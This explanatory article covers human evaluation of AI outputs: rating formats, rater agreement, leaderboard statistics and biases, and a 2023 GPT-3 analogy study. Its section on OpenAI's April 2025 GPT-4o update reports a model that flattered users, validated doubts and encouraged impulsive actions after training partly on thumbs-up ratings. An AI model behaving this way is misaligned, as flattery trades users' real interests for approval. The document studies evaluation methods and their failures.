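# Human evaluation of generative AI outputs: helpfulness ratings, harm ratings, changes in problem framing, and what small user studies can show

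## How people are asked to judge AI outputs

In human evaluation of generative AI, people judge what an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a summary, an image or a plan. Companies rely on these judgments to compare models and train new ones. Researchers in design, education and psychology use them to find out whether AI help benefits people. Computers can check some outputs automatically, such as answers to multiple-choice questions. But no answer key exists for whether a suggestion was useful to someone trying to solve a problem, so evaluators have to ask people.

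Researchers mostly ask whether an AI output helped, whether it could do harm, and whether it changed how the person sees the problem they are working on. The answers depend a good deal on who gives them and when. An *evaluator* is anyone who judges an AI output, and an *item* is one output given to evaluators.

### Who judges, and when

When a learner driver asks a chatbot for a two-week study plan for the written driving test, who can judge whether the plan is good?

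A paid rater can read an AI output on a screen and, a minute or two later, score it or choose between it and another. Researchers find such raters on online platforms like Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money. Paid raters are quick and plentiful, but a few of them can produce most of the judgements in a large dataset. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected more than 160,000 comparisons between answers, and roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The workers also did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

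A driving instructor, the expert in this example, knows what the test covers and will notice that the plan skips road signs. But the instructor doesn't know this particular learner, who may already know the signs and struggle with stopping distances. Experts are also scarce, and a study may have only one. In *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies* (Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023), a single researcher did the first screening of 480 AI-written analogies.

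Only the learner knows whether the plan fitted the evenings available and made the rules any clearer. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* that standard evaluation leaves this view out because it relies on third parties who never worked with the system. In *What makes LLM-generated Answers Valuable for Research Problem Reframing?*, Sood, Wan and colleagues instead had seven research students judge AI answers to questions the students had written about their own research.

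When a rating is made matters as much as who makes it. An instructor who reads the plan before anybody has studied from it and thinks it looks useful is giving a *predicted rating*. The learner can also give one at first glance. After following the plan for two weeks, the learner can give an *in-use rating* of how helpful it was. The driving test score is a *measured result* because it shows what the learner achieved, independently of what they say about the help. Any of the three can be high while the others are low. A plan may look thorough but be miserable to follow, and a learner who enjoys following a plan may still fail on road signs.

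Ding and colleagues collected both predicted and in-use ratings of analogies. Their researcher marked each analogy as potentially useful or not. Participants then tried to use some of the analogies on a design problem and rated how helpful each had been. The two sets of judgements showed no correlation. This is limited evidence, because one person made all the predictions and had already approved more than four fifths of the analogies participants received, which left little room for a correlation to appear.

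In-use ratings can also disagree with measured results. Lee and colleagues had people solve crosswords with help from one of four language models (systems that generate text), most of them versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Users rated one model as clearly the most helpful, but it significantly raised the share of correct letters on only one of five puzzles, and people did worse with it on another. The researchers suspected that users mistook fluent, confident errors for help. In a multiple-choice quiz from the same work, however, the favourite model did bring the highest accuracy. These models are long out of date, but the suspected problem isn't specific to them, because people who need help usually can't spot every wrong answer.

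Measured results have weaknesses too. The test score depends on the learner's memory, nerves and other reading as well as the plan, and it may be a poor measure of how well the learner drives. Open-ended work often has no score, so researchers ask experts to grade what people produced. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) had 15 highly skilled participants grade other designers' work for novelty and usefulness. These grades are still opinions, but they count as measured results because the experts judge what the person made, regardless of how that person felt about the AI's help.

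### Why harm gets its own question

Suppose the study plan is clear and well paced but wrong about who gives way at a roundabout. An evaluator with only one rating scale might give it four out of five, and another might give the same score to a plan that is dull but entirely correct. A reader couldn't tell from the scores which plan contained an error that might cause a crash.

Helpfulness and harmlessness diverge more sharply when the request is itself harmful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. The more complete and better organised answer is more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, but also more harmful. Annotators on that project therefore ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and treated the two as independent.

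In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected two separate sets of data. In one, workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful answer; in the other, they tried to provoke it and chose the more harmful answer. The results give a good reason to ask about helpfulness and harm separately. A scoring model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance at predicting people's choices in the other. Too much weight on avoiding harm leads to bland answers that don't meet the person's needs, while too much weight on helping leads a model to assist with requests it should refuse.

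Judging harm also calls for a different rater than judging helpfulness. The learner is well placed to say whether the plan helped, but the wrong rule about roundabouts endangers other drivers, and a learner who believes the rule will not report it. Researchers commonly ask outside evaluators for a *harm flag*, a yes-or-no mark that an item is potentially harmful. Evaluators predict the harm from reading the item, without observing what happens when someone uses it. A harm flag is therefore much closer to a predicted rating than to an in-use one, even when it appears in a table beside helpfulness scores from people who did use the output.

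### Adding to a problem and changing it

Asking whether an output changed how someone sees a problem is harder, because the problem first has to be written down. A *problem formulation* is a person's statement of what the problem is. Ding and colleagues divided it into four parts: the stakeholder (who has the problem), the context, the goal and the obstacle.

The usual illustration of reframing a problem is a slow elevator. In the version in *To solve big issues like climate change* (Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann, 2021), the tenants of an office building complain that the elevator takes too long. Most people look for ways to speed it up, such as a stronger motor, a better algorithm, or a new elevator. An experienced landlord might instead hang mirrors beside the doors, because people look at themselves and stop noticing the wait. The elevator is as slow as before, but the landlord has solved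 a different problem, which is that waiting is annoying.

With a few invented details, the four parts look like this:

| | Original | Elaboration | Reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Tenants | Tenants, mainly on the upper floors | Tenants |
| Context | An office building | An office building at nine in the morning | An office building |
| Goal | A faster elevator | A faster elevator | A wait that does not annoy |
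| Obstacle | The motor is slow | The motor is slow when the car is full | People have nothing to do while they wait |

An *elaboration* only adds detail, without changing the goal. It can still be valuable, since knowing about the nine o'clock rush might lead to staggered working hours. A *reframing* rejects or replaces an assumption, a goal or an obstacle. Shin and colleagues warn that people often mistake reframing for rewording or polishing the description. "The lift is insufficiently rapid", for example, rewords the problem without reframing it.

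Ding and colleagues first sorted participants' answers into "adding" and "shifting", but their coders kept disagreeing because an answer that shifts the problem usually adds something as well. They switched to two separate yes-or-no marks for whether the answer added anything and whether it rejected anything. An answer that rejects anything counts as a reframing, even if it also adds something, and an answer that only adds counts as an elaboration.

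The idea comes from design research. Donald Schön argued in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that professionals have to set a problem before they can solve it, and that how they set it governs what information they attend to. Kees Dorst, a design researcher in Sydney, gave the idea a logical form in *The Nature of Design Thinking*: WHAT + HOW leads to VALUE. In ordinary problem solving, the designer knows the value and the principle that will deliver it (the HOW), and looks for the thing (the WHAT). The landlord wants contented tenants, assumes that quicker travel will make them so, and looks for a motor. In the harder kind of design, the landlord knows only that the tenants should be contented, and must find both the principle (take their minds off the wait) and the thing (a mirror). A *frame* is the proposal that a particular principle will lead to a particular value. *The core of 'design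 thinking' and its application* (Dorst, 2011) treats framing and the creation of new frames as core practices of design.

Dorst later broke frame creation into nine steps, which researchers have since turned into instructions for language models. In Sood and colleagues' summary, the first three steps examine what people have already tried, what makes the problem so hard, and how those closest to it behave. The next two consider other people who might matter and the deeper themes they share. The sixth creates the frame, largely through a creative leap. The last three test what would follow from the frame, discard what is not feasible, and build the rest into the organisations involved.

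Dorst's own main example is Kings Cross, a nightlife district in Sydney where governments had responded to drunken violence with tighter rules and more police. According to an article in The Conversation, designers instead imagined the district as a music festival. Festivals have toilets, transport home and something to do between acts. In Kings Cross the crowd peaked at one in the morning, the last train left shortly afterwards, and toilets were scarce. Better night buses, more amenities and volunteer guides followed. The new frame clearly produced ideas that the old one had not. However, the state also brought in strict lockout laws in 2014, and their effect on violence is hard to separate from that of the buses.

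To find out whether an AI output had this sort of influence, researchers can ask the person whether it challenged their thinking, have coders compare what the person wrote before and after seeing it, or have experts grade the new formulation. The first method records the person's experience, the second records a change in the text, and only the third addresses whether the change was an improvement. A new frame can easily be worse than the old one, as it would be if people installed mirrors to make the wait for a slow elevator less boring when the elevator was slow because a cable was fraying.

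### How far evaluators agree

When two evaluators judge the same items, the obvious check is how often they give the same answer. The trouble is that they will sometimes match by luck, and if one answer is rare they will match by luck nearly all the time. The statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two driving instructors each check 100 AI-written study plans for dangerous advice, and each flags six.

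| | Second instructor flags | Second instructor does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First instructor flags | 1 | 5 |
| First instructor does not flag | 5 | 89 |

The two instructors each flag six of the 100 plans, and they agree on 90. If they had flagged plans at random at that rate, they would still be expected to agree on almost 89% of them (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8872). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. Of the 11 plans that worried either instructor, only one worried both. If each instructor had flagged half the plans, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

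The formula can also be used to estimate kappa when a study reports only raw agreement. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with their workers' on about 320 pairs of answers and found agreement of about 63%. If the two options come up equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.26. Ding and colleagues report kappas of 1 for adding and 0.847 for rejecting, the two marks for changed problem formulations. Their two coders reached this agreement after five rounds of coding, debating and rewriting the definitions, so new coders given the same definitions might agree less.

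Agreement between raters can be low even when no one is wrong. Two learners can disagree about whether a plan was helpful and both be right, because it helped only one of them. But if two instructors disagree about whether the plan misstates the law, one of them must be mistaken.

### Reading a small study

A *confidence interval* is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If 14 of 20 learners (70%) call the plan helpful, the usual 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 140 of 200, it narrows to about 63% to 76%.

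A *control condition* is a comparison group that does the same task without the AI output under study. If 80% of the learners who used the plan pass the test, that doesn't show whether the plan helped unless we also know how many pass with the ordinary handbook. People can also serve as their own comparison. In the quiz that Lee and colleagues ran, each person answered half the questions with a model's help and half without.

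An *exploratory study* looks for possibilities and questions without fixing a hypothesis and analysis in advance. Sood and colleagues describe their work with seven students as an exploratory first step. A pattern found this way needs to be tested on fresh data before anyone relies on it, because a researcher who looks at enough comparisons will find a striking one by chance. Shin and colleagues instead tested four hypotheses and chose to recruit 280 people, enough to likely detect a medium-sized effect.

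## Helpfulness scores and side-by-side votes from large groups of evaluators

AI companies and public voting sites collect thousands of judgements, so chance affects their results much less than it affects those of a study with 20 learners. But adding evaluators doesn't remove biases that most of them share. If confident wording sways most evaluators, for example, a larger group will only give a more precise measure of its effect.

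### Collecting the judgements

Researchers first choose the requests that the models will answer. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) compared four language models on seven existing collections of requests, such as "How do you make a good campfire?", and drew 100 at random from any collection that had more. Other researchers pick requests that are likely to separate the models, because two good answers to an easy request often end in a tie. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) ranked requests by how much two models' answers differed. The top fifth produced up to 54% fewer ties than a random selection. Choosing requests this way saves money, but it also makes the models look more different than they would in everyday use.

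In HELM Instruct, evaluators answered five multiple-choice questions about each answer, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each option stood for a score from 1 to 5, and paid workers also received guidelines with graded examples. The questions were separate because a single question about which answer is better would mix up preferences for detail and brevity. For example, when someone asked how to get the smell out of gym shoes, one answer suggested washing or a deodorising spray and another listed seven tips. People who want detail will prefer the list, while people in a hurry will prefer the short answer.

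Evaluators are hard to screen well. Zhang and colleagues started with 19 Mechanical Turk workers who had done well on an earlier project and tested them on 17 items that the researchers had scored themselves. The 16 they kept had scored within one point of the researchers more than 85% of the time. This test is lenient, because a worker who always answers 4 is within one point whenever the researchers' score is 3, 4 or 5. Two workers then rated each answer, for a combined 76 cents.

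A worker who passes the test may still stop paying attention later, so researchers hide checks among the real items. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included answers the same model had written to a different request. Evaluators rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers.

Evaluators who see two answers at once may favour one position on the screen, so software assigns the positions at random. This seems to work. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that on Compar:IA, a French government website where the public votes on chatbots' answers, the answer in position A won 49.94% of the votes that had a winner. The site also hides the models' names until after the vote.

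Finally, researchers have to combine the votes. In Boubdir and colleagues' study, up to 10 people voted on each comparison, and they agreed with one another about 70% of the time. The researchers averaged the votes and counted close results as ties. They also counted "both good" and "both bad" as ties, although the difference would matter a great deal to a user.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

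In a *side-by-side comparison*, an evaluator sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Zhang and colleagues argued for scoring each answer separately instead, because a comparison can't show how good either answer is. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a rating of 1,162 on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. From that rating, readers could tell that GPT-4 won more often than lower-rated models, but not whether it made things up 1% or 50% of the time.

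The separate scores showed differences that a single vote would have hidden. Several models came close to full marks for understandability, but all had more room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness. GPT-4 led most often overall, while Anthropic's Claude scored highest for understandability and harmlessness. The scores also depended on who gave them. Zhang and colleagues used two groups of paid workers and two AI models as evaluators, and the correlations between pairs of these evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell exactly together.

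The case for side-by-side comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in the 1920s that people compare two things more reliably than they judge one alone. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three translators judged each machine translation in three formats. In the first, they marked the errors in one translation and gave each error a category and a severity. In the second, they marked errors in two translations shown side by side. In the third, they only said which of two translations was better, and whether it was much better.

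| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, better one picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

The agreement figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two evaluators. Agreement was higher with side-by-side formats every time, but mostly by very little, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement for these experts was not significant. Consistency improved much more clearly. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked it the same way in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations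 separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side.

Marking errors in one translation at a time produced the fewest ties, but some of the extra differences in scores were probably noise. If a translator marks a mistake in one text and overlooks the same mistake in the other, two equally good translations get different scores.

The choice of format made little difference to how the systems ranked. All three formats gave the same order for the Chinese-to-English pairs and disagreed on only one English-to-German pair, where the quick format found no significant difference. The quick format, in which evaluators simply pick the better translation, is therefore an efficient choice for anyone who only needs a ranking, but fixing a translation requires the errors to be marked.

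There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to helpfulness. The translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023, for another purpose, and the side-by-side work in 2024, so experience may explain part of the gain. Song and colleagues also did not test 1-to-5 helpfulness scores, and marking errors is a more disciplined task than giving such scores. Hosking and colleagues compromised by showing evaluators two answers together but having them score each one separately. Earlier research had found that people agree most when they can see several outputs while scoring.

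### Why a mean of 1-to-5 scores can mislead

The numbers 1 to 5 on a helpfulness scale are ordered categories. A learner who rates one study plan 4 and another 3 found the first more helpful, but the ratings don't measure how much more. Taking a mean assumes that the steps between adjacent ratings are all the same size.

Suppose ten learners try plan A and all give it a 4. Ten others try plan B, and six give it a 5 and four give it a 2. Plan A has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.8. Now suppose the step from "helpful" to "extremely helpful" is really twice as big as the others, so that a 5 should count as a 6. Plan B then has the higher mean, 4.4 to 4.0, though no learner has changed their mind. Either way, the mean doesn't show that four in ten learners got little out of plan B, which is what a driving school would most want to know.

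Sometimes the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which plan has the higher average. If plan A has at least as large a share of 5s as plan B, at least as large a share of 4s and 5s together, and so on down the scale, then B's average can't be higher than A's, whatever the gaps. Readers can check this only if researchers publish how many people chose each score.

People also use scales differently, so a strict evaluator's 3 may be a generous one's 4. Song and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling each translator's error scores to a common average and spread. This is fair only if the evaluators judged similar material. If one evaluator happened to get better translations, rescaling makes those translations look worse than they are.

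Two nearly identical mean ratings may measure different things. Lee and colleagues found that one model scored an average of 4.20 out of 5 for helpfulness among people editing summaries and 4.21 among people writing metaphors. The first group rated how helpful the assistant was as a summarising tool, while the second rated how much they agreed that the system "helped me come up with new ideas".

### Turning votes into a ranking

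Side-by-side votes avoid the problem of uneven steps, but they only say who won each contest. To turn thousands of contests into one ranking, most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength and predicts the chance of a win from the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The strengths of models A and B are a and b. If they are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between them affects the probability, so analysts can set the zero point anywhere. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most likely.

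If voters prefer A in 32 of 50 contests, or 64%, the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.575. Leaderboards usually convert this to the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Multiplying by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, gives A a lead of 100 points.

With 50 votes, however, that lead is very uncertain. The simplest 95% interval for the win rate is 0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 50), or roughly 51% to 77%. In Elo points, A's lead could be anywhere from 5 to more than 200. About 1,000 votes would narrow the interval to between 61% and 67%, which still leaves a range of 78 to 123 points.

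The model can also predict results between competitors that were never paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This works only if a single number can represent each competitor's quality. Voters might well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can reproduce that. The formula also doesn't account for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win for each competitor and any other vote as two wins for the preferred one. Zilinskas and colleagues leave ties out.

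Huang and colleagues studied how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Checking every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough. That was two votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

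This is a worst case, because nobody would lose exactly those two votes by accident. It shows that the top two models were practically level, so a company's claim to first place meant little, but it doesn't cast doubt on a lead of 100 points built on thousands of votes. Rankings from MT-bench, where experts judge answers to carefully written requests, were noticeably more stable. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the requests are the likely reason.

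### What wins votes besides help

Zilinskas and colleagues studied which features of an answer are associated with winning a vote. They reconstructed the text that voters had seen in 137,293 French-language votes, then measured each answer's length, variety of vocabulary, and use of bold type, headings, lists and emoji. They added the differences between the two answers on these measures to the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the formula still includes a separate strength for each model, a link between bold type and winning can't arise merely because better models use more bold.

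With all the features included, a typical difference in bold type (one standard deviation) was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, the answer with more bold type would win about 52.6% of the time. Varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds and length with 8%. These advantages are small, but a model that often uses bold type benefits repeatedly, and many models have similar scores, so small advantages can change their ranks. When the researchers adjusted for formatting alone, one Mistral model dropped from 3rd place to 24th. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

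Adjusting the ranking for length and formatting may remove real quality along with decoration, because a longer answer may be more complete and bold type can help a reader find the point. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with outside tests and found no good evidence that the adjusted one measures ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. The site's own paper, *compar:IA* (2026), adds that fast answers may seem more reliable and that some voters may not read both answers, neither of which an adjustment for formatting would correct.

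An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect than votes alone. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer the same kinds of request either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of paid workers marked the errors in the answers and another scored their overall quality. Because the instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves.

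The workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. That figure alone doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may come across as assertive, but the missed errors suggest that tone had some influence on the quality scores.

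Even when workers noticed a factual error, it lowered an answer's score only a little. In a separate part of the study, Hosking and colleagues compared ten kinds of error with overall scores from other workers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and getting a fact wrong lowered it much less. The study's models date from 2023 and made more mistakes than current ones, but rarer mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

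Surge AI cites a Chatbot Arena vote in which the voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI sells data labelling, so it has a commercial interest in the failings of free public votes. Its hand-picked examples show that a careless voter can prefer a wrong answer, but not how often this happens.

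### Users and onlookers

Most of the evaluators so far were onlookers, who read and judged answers without having to use them. Lee and colleagues, whose crossword players overrated their AI helper, also compared users with onlookers. They asked 39 people to correct AI-written summaries of news articles and then say how helpful the system had been. Other workers, who had corrected nothing, judged a sample of the original summaries.

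The two groups favoured different models. Users gave the larger of two OpenAI models 4.20 out of 5 for helpfulness and the smaller one 3.40. Onlookers found the smaller model's summaries faithful to the article 89% of the time, and the larger model's 65%. This seems to be because the smaller model copied long stretches of the article. Copied text is unlikely to be inaccurate, but it makes a poor draft, and users had to change more of it.

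Neither group was wrong, because a few errors in a well-shaped draft are acceptable to an editor who will check every line but not to someone who will forward the summary unread. A company that chose its model by the onlookers' ratings would have suited the person forwarding the summary but annoyed the editor. In the metaphor task, users and onlookers again had different favourites, but with only 32 users none of those differences was statistically significant.

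### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In-use ratings therefore seem the better guide for a product that people use every day, but training a model on them can make it sycophantic. OpenAI collects enormous numbers of these ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update trained partly on them, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the ratings may have contributed to the problem.

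OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday and started restoring the old version on Monday.

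OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes, based on an early assessment, that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the user ratings.

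Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, but some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the update based on the user results.

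Those users were probably reporting their experience accurately. People like being agreed with, and someone who has just been told their impulsive plan is brilliant has no reason to press thumbs-down. The harm comes later, and they often never connect it with the answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for flattery before releases and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the user figures look good.

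### Public leaderboards and their critics

Public leaderboards face a similar problem, made harder because the companies being ranked want to win. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Companies advertise their rankings and use the results to choose between versions of their models.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that side-by-side votes favour answers that seem helpful and put little weight on whether they are correct, honest or safe. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that the leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. That seems too strong, because many voters can tell whether a poem is good or which of two paragraphs is clearer, and for such requests persuading the reader is a large part of the task. The criticism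 is strongest when voters can't check the answer.

A second line of criticism concerns how companies compete on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million votes and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best version's score. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

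Even if all 27 versions are equally good, each score contains some luck, so the highest is likely to be inflated by it. To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the two scores overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit that noise by publishing only its best score. With margins of roughly 21 points either way, publishing the better of two identical entries would raise the published score by an estimated 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 21.

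The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Arena's argument is stronger for the part of the gain that comes from luck, since new votes do remove it. For models with more than 10 versions in testing at once, Arena promised to label the score "provisional" until the model had gathered 2,000 new votes after release.

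Testing 27 versions can also identify one that really is better at winning votes, and that version will keep its advantage when fresh votes are collected. Arena considers this a benefit, because a leaderboard should help companies find their best model. Whether users benefit depends on why the version wins. It may explain things more clearly, or it may only be more emphatic and use more bold type, in which case the company has used public votes to select for style.

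Singh and colleagues also objected that the big companies learn more from the site than anyone else. Companies see what people ask in each contest, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests judged by an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

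Arena also disputed that the site favours large companies. It said that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues had found no private versions from academic laboratories in the first three months of 2025. The policy and this finding can both be true, because a small laboratory rarely has 27 versions of a model to test.

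## The 2023 analogy experiment: helpfulness ratings and changes in problem formulation

In 2023, Ding and colleagues gave people analogies written by GPT-3 to use on a design problem. They then asked how helpful the analogy had been and what people would now add to or change in their understanding of the problem. The median helpfulness rating was 4 out of 5, and more than 80% of the written answers contained some change. A leaderboard vote would have shown which answer people preferred, but not whether it changed how they saw the problem. GPT-3 is obsolete, but researchers still ask both questions, and the experiment shows how much the answers depend on how they ask them.

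### How GPT-3 wrote the analogies

A cross-domain analogy links two situations that look different but work alike. Psychologists often illustrate it with a puzzle by Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. A general attacking a fortress along mined roads faces a similar problem, and can solve it by splitting the army into small groups that arrive from all sides. The doctor can likewise aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Few people think of the general unprompted, because a medical problem mostly reminds them of other medical problems. Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could supply the distant analogies that people rarely recall on their own.

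The researchers wrote six design problems, on subjects such as food insecurity, smartphones in schools and new jobs for drivers facing competition from autonomous vehicles. Each problem had the four parts of a problem formulation (stakeholder, context, goal and obstacle), and they asked GPT-3 to produce another problem with the same four parts. In early trials, this layout worked better than asking the model to summarise the problem in abstract terms first. GPT-3 tended to change the stakeholder and context while keeping the goal and obstacle similar, as a cross-domain analogy requires.

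The researchers tried four versions of the instructions and generated 20 analogies per problem with each, for a total of 480. One version contained no example of a good analogy, two contained one example each, and the last contained three. The researcher who screened the analogies didn't know which version had produced each one.

| Examples in the instructions | Judged potentially useful | Judged useful and not a repeat |
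|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 43% |
| One (a sales manager) | 82% | 70% |
| One (Duncker's tumour) | 80% | 77% |
| Three | 67% | 65% |

Without an example, GPT-3 gave repetitive analogies that were close to the original problem. For school pupils choosing a university subject, it repeatedly gave the analogy of recent graduates choosing a job.

For the experiment with participants, Ding and colleagues used only the 120 analogies from the prompt that included Duncker's tumour problem. They removed 11 that were repeats, near copies of the original problem or badly formed, and dropped one more at random so the rest could be paired. The remaining 108 included some that the screener had thought unlikely to help. The ratings therefore apply to lightly filtered output from the best of four prompts, and a casual request to GPT-3 might have produced worse analogies.

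### What the participants did

Ding and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States through Prolific and paid each of them $5.25 for half an hour. Each person received one design problem. They first wrote down which characteristics of its stakeholder, context or other parts were important to consider, and proposed a solution.

Next they read an analogy and described what the two problems had in common and how they differed. They then answered the question about change, "What might you add/change to your understanding of the problem components?" After proposing another solution, they rated how helpful it had been to compare the problems, on a scale from 1 ("not helpful at all") to 5 ("very helpful"), with 3 labelled neutral and 4 labelled helpful. They then repeated these steps with a second analogy. The researchers excluded thirteen people who dropped out before finishing the second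 round, which left 110 people and 220 answers.

One of the six problems concerned travel agents who wanted to reopen after the pandemic but couldn't find staff, because people had left the industry. GPT-3 offered the analogy of a farmer who wanted a bigger crop but couldn't afford pesticides, even though the rules on them had been relaxed. A participant who read this replied that the agency's real trouble was paying staff, not finding them. After being closed for so long, it had no money for wages, and without staff it couldn't earn any.

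The farmer's lack of money seems to have led the participant to consider a new obstacle for the travel agency. This reframing matters in practice because an agency that can't pay wages needs a loan more than a better job advertisement. But it isn't necessarily an improvement. In the original problem, workers had left the industry, and the participant couldn't find out which obstacle was the real one without a travel agency to examine.

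Other participants changed their problem formulations much less. One was working on how people stuck at home could find interesting places nearby. After reading about a software company trying to learn what its users wanted, this participant said they would add specific locations to the problem, which is an elaboration. Another read about a child who refused to take medicine and suggested that the travel agents win back former employees with personal letters, which is a new solution to the same problem.

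### Four in five changed something, one in ten reframed

Ding and colleagues report that 185 of the 220 answers added something, 23 rejected something and 22 did both. Separating the overlapping groups gives a clearer picture:

| What the answer did | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added something and rejected nothing | 163 | 74% |
| Added something and rejected something | 22 | 10% |
| Only rejected something | 1 | under 1% |
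| Neither | 34 | 15% |

According to the paper's abstract, the analogies led to observable changes in problem formulation in about 80% of cases. Nearly nine in ten of those changes were elaborations, so the 80% figure does not mean that four in five people saw their problem in a new light.

The two coders reached high kappas for adding and rejecting only after revising their definitions. These kappas come from 50 answers that both coded. One of them then coded the other 170 alone.

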